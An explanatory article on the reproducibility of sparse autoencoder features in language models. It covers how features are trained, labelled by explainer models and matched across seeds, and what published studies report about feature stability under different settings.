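# How reproducible are interpretability findings when seeds, explainer models and software versions change?

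## How an interpretability finding is made and what reproducing it means

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities a neural network computes internally and what they represent. Applied to language models, it yields claims such as "this model has a feature for percent signs", meaning that an identifiable part of the model's internal state becomes active when a percent sign appears in the text. Researchers reach such claims through a chain of tools. A small network breaks the internal state into parts, a second language model describes each part, and a third tests the description. Every tool has settings, several of the tools involve chance, and all of them can change while the model under study stays the same. The reproducibility of a finding depends partly on how much of it would remain true after such changes.

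The percent-sign feature is a real example from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features found in open models. It is number 5923 in a set made for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind.

### From raw text to a set of features

Researchers first run ordinary text through the subject model, the model whose internals they are studying. The model splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and at every layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. For feature 5923, the text came from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. The activations came from the residual stream just after layer 16. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

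A single number in an activation rarely means much, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

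Here *h* is the activation. The encoder, on the left, turns it into a longer list *z* with one number per feature. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero and keeps the rest positive. The number *z<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly feature *i* fires. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each *z<sub>i</sub>* by that feature's column of *W<sub>dec</sub>*, called its decoder vector, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction *ĥ*. An SAE's decoder vectors together form its dictionary. The Gemma dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 78 fire on an average token.

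Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second encourages sparsity and is weighted by α. Ideally it would count the features that fire, but that count stays flat under small changes in *z*, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of all firing strengths. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every firing strength and doubling every decoder vector. Most training code prevents this by holding the decoder vectors at length 1.

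A second side effect, called shrinkage, is harder to remove. If a token involves one feature of true strength *a* and the decoder vector has length 1, the SAE minimises (*a* − *z*)² + α*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − α/2. Every activation is therefore too weak by α/2, and any feature weaker than α/2 is set to zero.

TopK avoids this shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed rule that keeps the *k* largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which applied it to images. Suppose a token involves three features at right angles to one another, with strengths 5, 3 and 0.4. An L1 penalty with α = 1 gives 4.5, 2.5 and 0, while TopK with *k* = 2 gives 5, 3 and 0. The drawback is that *k* is the same for every token, so a token with only one feature still gets two places. The Gemma dictionary is instead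 a JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature learns a threshold, passes any value above it unchanged and outputs zero below it.

The standard summary of how well a dictionary does its job is explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation and 𝔼 is the mean over many tokens. Perfect reconstruction gives 1. A dictionary that did no better than answering every time with the average activation would get 0, and a value of 0.8 means that the squared error is a fifth of what that lazy answer leaves. The figure describes the dictionary as a whole and is nearly blind to any one rare feature. Feature 5923 fires on 0.224% of tokens, about one in 450, so deleting it would leave the reconstruction of all the other tokens untouched. The formula also contains nothing about meaning, and nothing in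 it stops two dictionaries made of different vectors from reaching the same value.

### From a feature to a claim

At this point feature 5923 consists of a vector and a firing rule, and it has no name yet. To name it, researchers collect snippets of text where it fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens through their subject models and picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature. Researchers can take the snippets where the feature fires most strongly, sample at random from all of them, or sample evenly across weak and strong firings. One such random sample is called a draw.

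The snippets go to the explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fired, listed the strength of each firing after each snippet, and asked the explainer for a concise description of the pattern. An SAE can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million of them this way at $200.

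Neuronpedia shows explanations of feature 5923 from three explainer models. GPT-4o mini wrote "percentage symbols and related syntax", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Percentage signs followed by specific characters", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "% formatting". These explanations look similar but support different predictions. The percent sign in "Inflation rose to 4%" states a percentage, while in many programming languages a percent sign inside a string marks where a value will go. The first explanation covers both uses, but a programmer would take the third to mean only the use in strings.

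A scorer could help decide between the three explanations of feature 5923. The scorer, also a language model, receives an explanation and a set of snippets and predicts where the feature fires. The score measures how well these predictions agree with the recorded activations. Gerasimov and colleagues use a standard pipeline of this kind and score each explanation on snippets that were not used to generate it. Neuronpedia lists no scores for feature 5923, so its explanations are untested there.

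Researchers then rely on the feature's name when they make further claims. They add its decoder vector to the activations to steer what the model writes, monitor it as a warning sign, or place it in a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out one task. These uses introduce a second meaning of "for percent signs", because a feature can fire on percent signs in the input or push the model to produce them. Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature when it causes an easily described property of the model's output, and they test such features by intervening on the model as it writes. The ten next tokens that feature 5923 promotes most all contain a percent sign. Neuronpedia also lists a feature in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, that GPT-3.5 Turbo described as "percentage values expressed with a percentage sign", but only one of the ten tokens it promotes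 most contains a percent sign. Calling both "the percent-sign feature" would hide this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with them.

### What can change while the model stays the same

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the first question in this kind of research is how much an interpretation depends on how the researcher measured it. In the chain above, that dependence could enter at the following points.

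| Step | Choices that leave the subject model alone | For feature 5923 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | text, amount of text, context length, layer, number format | Pile without copyrighted parts; contexts of 1,024 tokens; after layer 16; 32-bit numbers |
| Train the SAE | seed, data order, number of features, sparsity rule and its strength, length of training | 16,384 features; JumpReLU; about 78 firing per token; no seed listed |
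| Gather examples | text, snippet length, number of snippets, sampling rule, draw | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, from the same collection |
| Explain | explainer and its version, prompt, whether it sees firing strengths or promoted tokens | three explainers, two prompt formats |
| Score | scorer, type of test, choice of snippets where the feature is silent | none |
| Build further claims | strength of the intervention, prompts, measure of success | promoted tokens only |

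The seed in the second row is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. It carries no information about the subject model, and researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. Changing the text, however, can change a finding for a good reason, because a feature may respond to something that appears only in computer code.

### Three ways to check the same claim

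The most basic check is a rerun, in which someone runs the same prompts through the same model, dictionary and code to see whether feature 5923 fires on the same tokens as before. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code, steps and conditions. Small gaps in the record can prevent this. The page for feature 5923 lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, which passes every positive value. The two functions give different results for any token whose value is positive but below the JumpReLU threshold, so someone working from that page alone would have to guess which to use. A successful rerun shows that the record is complete and the computation repeatable, but it would also reproduce any bug in the code.

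A more demanding check changes one part, such as the seed, the data sample or the explainer, and keeps the rest. The raw numbers will differ, but the conclusion must hold. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result replicable if the same analysis gives a qualitatively similar answer on different data, and robust if a different analysis does so on the same data. A new seed fits neither definition well, since it changes only the random numbers.

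This check also requires deciding exactly what the original conclusion was. Features come in no fixed order, so there is no reason to expect feature 5923 in a retrained dictionary to concern percent signs. Researchers have to search the new dictionary for a feature whose vector is similar enough to count as the same, and the similarity threshold is another setting they must choose. The claim that some feature in the dictionary fires on percent signs is easier to reproduce than the claim that a particular vector is the model's representation of percent signs. A claim about what share of all features have a clear meaning could hold up even if no individual feature reappeared.

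The third check is whether an independent method, outside the chain, leads to the same conclusion. This is unusually easy to test for percent signs, because a plain text search finds every one in a corpus without a language model. One can then count how often feature 5923 fires on percent signs and how often it fires elsewhere. One could also train a simple classifier on activations labelled "percent sign" or "no percent sign" and compare its direction with the decoder vector. Most features can't be checked this easily, because a text search can't identify concepts such as mild sarcasm.

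The National Academies found that some fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" interchangeably and that others give them opposite meanings, so readers need to check what a paper means by either word. In the terminology that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2016, a result was reproducible if a different team obtained it with materials that team had developed independently, which is much closer to the third check than to a rerun. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further. They ask that a method find the same mechanisms across runs and that an interpretation also hold on inputs unlike those that produced it.

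### A measure that repeats and a measure that is right

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, study explanation scores and say outright that they test only the first, on the ground that a score has to be consistent before anyone can argue about what it captures. One of their gauges is the intraclass correlation:

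$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance in scores between features. The denominator adds the variance in the same feature's score across repetitions. If the variance between features were 0.04 and the variance within a feature 0.01, the ICC would be 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores came from real differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values under 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good.

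Results can have a high ICC and still be wrong. The National Academies illustrate this with arrows that land in a tight cluster near the edge of a target. They warn that if nobody knows where the bull's-eye is, a tighter cluster gives no assurance of greater accuracy. The warning applies to SAEs because there is no list of the true features of Gemma 2 2B, for example, to check a dictionary against.

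Researchers can look for cases that would expose a wrong interpretation. In a toy example from Lee and colleagues, a model translating into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor", and one neuron controls the choice of the masculine form. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron's firing fits "doctor" and "male" equally well, and repeating the analysis on such text cannot show which is right. Feature 5923 has the same problem. In financial news, percent signs and percentages nearly always appear together, so an explainer could call it a feature for percentages on every draw, and a scorer could confirm that every time. Checking the label requires text in which the two appear separately, such as a computer program that uses percent signs without percentages, or an article that spells out "four per cent".

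Scores also need this kind of test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer outperforms, on the same test items, every rule that ignores the explanation. If a rule based only on how the items were constructed can match the scorer, the score may be perfectly reproducible and still carry no information about whether "percentage symbols and related syntax" is a good description.

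## Comparing the features of two dictionaries

Features come in no fixed order, so researchers have to pair them up before counting how many two dictionaries share. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates this with a shuffled SAE. Reordering the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's features and reconstructions unchanged, but someone comparing it with the original position by position would find almost nothing in common.

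The numbering of features is arbitrary only if the runs start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching features across Gemma's layers probably depended on this shared seed.

### Pairing by direction

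The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1 it equals their dot product. The simplest pairing rule takes each feature in dictionary *A* and finds its nearest neighbour in dictionary *B*, the feature with the highest cosine. The average of these cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

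$$MMCS(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, b_j)$$

where *F* is the number of features in *A*. Nothing in this rule stops several features in *A* from choosing the same feature in *B*. One-to-one matching rules that out. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the pairing with the highest total cosine without trying every possibility. The two rules disagree on this small example:

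| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and the MMCS is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.82. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so the average falls to (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the nearest-neighbour rule gives three matches and one-to-one matching gives two.

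A feature's one-to-one match also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the cosine between A1 and B2 were 0.80 instead of 0.30, the matching with the highest total would pair A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.60 instead of 1.50. A1 and B1 would no longer be matched, even though they are the most similar pair in the table.

Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched features was essentially the same under both rules, and that the exceptions were mostly features whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two sets of matched features and got an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. They use nearest neighbours because this takes much less computation. Raising the threshold, by contrast, steadily reduced the share of stable features in every type of SAE they tried, but the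 ranking of the types stayed the same.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn one-to-one matching into a single score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

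Here π ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and the table above would score 0.75. Dividing by the lengths removes differences in scale from the score. The absolute value means that a vector and its exact opposite count as the same. This is lenient for an SAE whose features only activate positively, because the two vectors would push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor to run one such comparison for 65,536 features.

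A single average can hide differences between common and rare features. Song and colleagues compared two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small open model from EleutherAI. The mean cosine similarity was 0.964 for the features that fired most often and 0.514 for the rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens.

### What counts as the same feature

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also compares encoder rows, which determine when features fire. A feature's encoder row and decoder vector are equal at the start of training but can diverge. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

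The two conditions can give very different results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder agreed on the partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 test. That share rose to 28.9% at 50 million tokens. Agreement on the partner alone is weak evidence that two features match. In one pair that met this condition, the explanation was about medical topics in one dictionary and mathematical expressions in the other. Shared starting weights may also have inflated agreement. Two of the three example pairs listed in the paper have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different seeds.

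Some evidence suggests that features with a high cosine similarity have similar meanings. Paulo and Belrose show one pair, with a similarity of 0.75, that is about percent signs in both dictionaries, although they picked it partly because both explanations scored well. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the two explanations in a matched pair were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those between 0.336 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group covers too wide a range to show whether 0.7 is a better cut-off than 0.6 or 0.9.

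### What random vectors would score

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which may not sound like a close match. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, however, two random vectors are almost always close to right angles. Take one fixed vector of length 1 and draw another at random in *d* dimensions. The squares of the random vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and its cosine with the fixed vector behaves like a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The chance that this cosine exceeds some value *t* is roughly e<sup>−*dt*²/2</sup>. Among *F* random vectors, the best cosine should lie near the value of *t* that only one of them is expected to exceed:

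$$F e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, this gives 0.16. The approximation is slightly high, and a more precise calculation gives an average best cosine of about 0.14. The chance that any of the 16,384 random vectors reaches 0.7 is practically zero, so a match at that threshold can't be a coincidence between random directions. Ruling out patterns that SAE training would produce even on an untrained model requires a different control.

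Averages such as MMCS are harder to interpret without a random baseline, because the baseline changes with the size of the model and the dictionary. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact baseline, which came within 0.03% of the measured values in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu also tracked SAEs as they trained on a small 128-dimensional transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. By then, the decoder vectors from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. The similarity of TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value.

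On Pythia-410M, Liu found agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline after enough training. These multiples aren't directly comparable with the arithmetic model's lower ones, because the baselines differ. The arithmetic model's baseline is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries could score only 3.3 times random. For Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, a dictionary of 8,192 features would have a baseline of about 0.12, and 4.3 to 4.7 times that is a cosine of only 0.51 to 0.56. Reporting the raw score and the baseline side by side is safer. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, does this by running the same matching on two random dictionaries of the same size.

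Liu also found a case in which a high score was misleading. Some training recipes "resample" dead features by assigning new vectors to features that have stopped firing. This raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned, so stopping at epoch 10 would have made reproducibility look excellent when it was not.

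*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that reconstruction can look finished in short training runs while the similarity of decoder vectors is still within 1.5% of its random baseline. The square-root formula above is off by about a tenth, so it is too crude for a difference this small. In the Gemma experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens were only modestly worse at reconstruction than the reference, but hardly any of their features passed the 0.7 test.

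### How much a few runs can tell

Averages say little about whether a particular feature would return. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this directly. They train one SAE as the anchor and *N* more with other seeds, then count the further runs that contain a match for feature *i*:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

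The bracket is 1 if run *k* contains a match and 0 otherwise, so the result estimates the probability that the feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if this estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment on GPT-2, they trained 96 SAEs, which left 95 other runs to compare with each anchor. A stable feature had to have a match in at least 91 of them, and an unstable one in no more than 4. The average estimate was about 0.75.

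If a feature's true probability of returning in a new run is 0.75, it will return in both of two further runs 56% of the time (0.75²), in only one of them 38% of the time and in neither 6% of the time. A feature with a probability of 0.95 will return in both 90% of the time. Since both features often return twice, two returns out of two can't show that a feature is stable. To conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, the feature would have to return in all of 59 further runs, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05.

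Few projects can do that many runs, but averages need only a few. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs gave a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC, because random variation in individual features largely averages out over thousands of them. Comparing every pair of runs adds less information than it seems to, because the pairs share runs. With five runs, for example, each run appears in four of the ten pairs.

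Two further runs can also show something about how much the reappearance probability varies across features. Suppose the average is 0.75. If every feature had that probability, 56% would return in both runs. If three quarters of the features always returned and the rest never did, 75% would return in both. The counts could therefore distinguish these two dictionaries, though they wouldn't establish which features were reliable.

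### Similar vectors, different behaviour

Two features can have the same decoder vector and still fire on different text. For example, one might fire on every percent sign and the other only on percent signs that follow a number. They would count as identical in a comparison of decoder vectors, but would give very different results if used to flag unusual code.

A direct check is to run both SAEs on the same new text and correlate the firing strengths of the matched features. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports both this correlation and decoder similarity for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models. One SAE design came close to the best method on decoder similarity but fell well behind it on the correlation. Choi and colleagues abbreviate the correlation as MCC, but Song and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a comparison of vectors.

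Part of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to estimate all firing strengths in a single step. Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,072 known vectors. A TopK SAE recovered the vectors with an average cosine of 0.982, but its firing strengths correlated with the true ones at only 0.862. Keeping the vectors fixed and recalculating the best strengths for each input raised the correlation to 0.947.

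Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and firing in one formula. It measures how far apart two features are in what they add to the activations, relative to the size of what the first one adds:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of firing strengths, and *r* is the overall size of the second list divided by that of the first. If all three are 1, the error is 0. If the vectors are identical and the features fire equally strongly overall, but ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is above Li's limit of 0.25 for a good match.

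This limit is much stricter than the usual decoder-cosine threshold of 0.7. For given *c* and ρ, the formula is smallest at *r* = *c*ρ, where it equals 1 − *c*²ρ², so a pair can pass only if *c*ρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 count as the same under the usual threshold, but they are poor substitutes for each other because the error is at least 0.51 even if they fire in perfect proportion.

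Someone who wants to edit a model cares about the effect on its output. Li tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing a feature's contribution at one layer and separately removing its match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the output was no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li randomly reassigned the matches, or when Li kept every decoder vector and shuffled the encoder rows, even though every pair in the second case had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

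Running the rest of the model for every feature takes a lot of compute, so Li also tried to predict the outcome. A rule that used only the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting, but it needed a decoder threshold of 0.96. Predictions based on the layer error were wrong for at most 1.3%. They can fail because later layers can enlarge a small difference or cancel a large one, and one of the wrong predictions remained wrong on a third, independent set of images.

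## How many features return when only the seed changes

Published estimates of how many features return after a change of seed run from 3% to 92%. Much of this spread comes from the settings of the SAE, and some from the way researchers count. Three studies of TopK dictionaries fall inside that range:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Pythia-160M, output of the sixth feed-forward block | GPT-2, residual stream at layer 7 | Pythia-160M, residual stream at layer 8 |
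| Features in each dictionary | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Runs | 9 | 96 | 3 |
| Measure | share of features whose encoder row and decoder vector both match | average chance that a decoder vector finds a match in a new run | average cosine of paired decoder vectors |
| Result | 42% | about 75% | 0.82 |

The last row mixes units, because the first two results are shares of features and 0.82 is an average similarity. That average could come from every pair scoring 0.82, or from most pairs scoring near 1 and the rest near 0. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58.

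The 42% figure comes from a single pair of runs. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries and counted the features that appeared in only one of the nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, 1.3% would be unmatched after eight new runs (0.58<sup>8</sup>). The actual share was about 35%, so most features that lacked a match in one new run also lacked one in all the others. The share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features may never have a match, however many dictionaries one trains.

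Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features. These dictionaries were also four times as wide, with about 131,000 features, so we can't tell how much the model and the dictionary width each affected the overlap.

With 96 runs, Gerasimov and colleagues could sort individual features. They classed 52.2% as stable and 9.8% as unstable. For the overall average to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must return in about 60% of runs on average, so a single retraining is weak evidence about any of them. A second table in the paper lists 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size, so differences of a few points between settings are hard to interpret.

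### Width, sparsity and length of training

Letting more features fire on each token improves reconstruction but makes a TopK dictionary less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902 and the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) raised *k* as high as 256 on Pythia-70M. They trained three dictionaries per setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs, a much easier test than 91 out of 95. The stable share was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Dead features explain part of this drop, since only 21% of the features at *k* = 256 fired often enough to count as live, but even among the live features only about 16% were stable.

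Wider dictionaries usually reproduce less well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also had twice the *k*. Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features in nine combinations of model and layer. The stable share fell in seven and rose in the other two, both at layer 4 of a small model. The size of the effect varied. The unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but only from 3.1% to 4.0% at layer 10 of GPT-2.

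Stability also depends on the layer. In the 16,384-feature dictionaries for GPT-2, 21.9% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. On Pythia-160M, by contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap hardly changed across the middle layers and was lower in the early layers and the last one.

Longer training helps up to a point. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion, excluding features that matched in only one of the two other runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly. More computing power alone would probably not make these dictionaries fully reproducible.

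### The conflict over L1 and TopK

Researchers disagree about whether an L1 penalty or TopK gives more reproducible features. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

| | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2: features active per token | 62 | 64 |
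| stable features | 81.0% | 52.2% |
| unstable features | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| explained variance | 0.833 | 0.892 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M: PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B: PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |

On GPT-2, the L1 dictionaries were more stable than the TopK dictionaries but reconstructed worse, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained against 10.8%. Worse reconstruction can't be the whole reason for their stability, because an L1 dictionary with 91 active features reconstructed almost as well as a TopK dictionary with 32 (0.856 against 0.862), yet 76.4% of its features were stable, against 61.9%.

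The two groups' L1 dictionaries differed in how well they reproduced, and the groups' different measures don't explain the conflict. With thresholds of 0.7 for a match and 95% of runs for stability, if 81% of features are stable, the average nearest-neighbour cosine must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54, even if all the other features contribute nothing. Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries for Pythia averaged only 0.47. Their one-to-one matching can lower an average, but it usually makes little difference.

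The subject model could be responsible, since earlier evidence in favour of L1 also comes from GPT-2. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary L1-trained SAEs on that model learned similar features from different seeds. But L1 also had the higher match rate in a comparison on Gemma 2 2B. In the data-size comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, at the same layer that Song and colleagues used, 47.3% of features matched for an L1 dictionary trained on 50 million tokens and 28.9% for BatchTopK, a TopK variant that limits active features across a whole batch of tokens. This is weak evidence, because those runs differed in the amount of data and may have shared their starting weights.

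Dead features may also explain why Song and colleagues' L1 dictionaries for Pythia scored lower than their TopK ones. The L1 dictionaries contained more dead and very rare features, and PW-MCC weights all features equally. A dead feature gets no training signal from reconstruction, so its vector is more or less arbitrary and should score about 0.14, the random value for a dictionary of this size. About half of the L1 dictionary would have to be dead for its live features to average 0.82, as in the TopK dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 dictionaries can't have had many dead features with arbitrary vectors, since only 0.3% of their features were unstable.

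Scoring live features separately would show how much of the gap this explains. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder vector exceeds 0.1.

Tuning may also have contributed. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia these were *k* = 20, the smallest value they tried, and an L1 penalty of 0.06, the strongest they tried, so a stronger penalty might have raised the L1 score. On Gemma, however, the best settings were inside the ranges they searched, and TopK still led by 0.22.

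An L1 penalty also doesn't fix the number of active features. When Ghosh and colleagues used the two weakest penalties from the same list on Gemma, about 1,290 and 910 features fired per token. Song and colleagues selected stronger penalties, but their L1 dictionaries may still have been much less sparse than the GPT-2 dictionaries, where 62 or 91 features fired.

Dead features and different sparsity are plausible reasons for the low L1 scores, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole gap, so the conflict remains unresolved. Researchers could test this directly by training both types on GPT-2 and Pythia with the same code and equal numbers of active features, and reporting live features separately. Until then, the evidence that L1 is more stable applies only to GPT-2.

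### What unstable features are like

Unstable features tend to be rare. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. In Song and colleagues' data, much of the rise in similarity with frequency happens at the rare end:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
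| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

This may be why Lim and colleagues found frequency to be a poor guide. They left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, which removed most of the features in the first two rows. Among the remaining features, a randomly chosen stable one fired more often than a randomly chosen unstable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Paulo and Belrose also found a good number of unmatched features that fired more often than those shared by all nine runs.

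Lim and colleagues predicted stability better from a feature's surroundings. They averaged its cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, and this "crowding" was higher for the stable feature in 82% of such pairs. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation, so the matches weren't just accidents of a crowded region.

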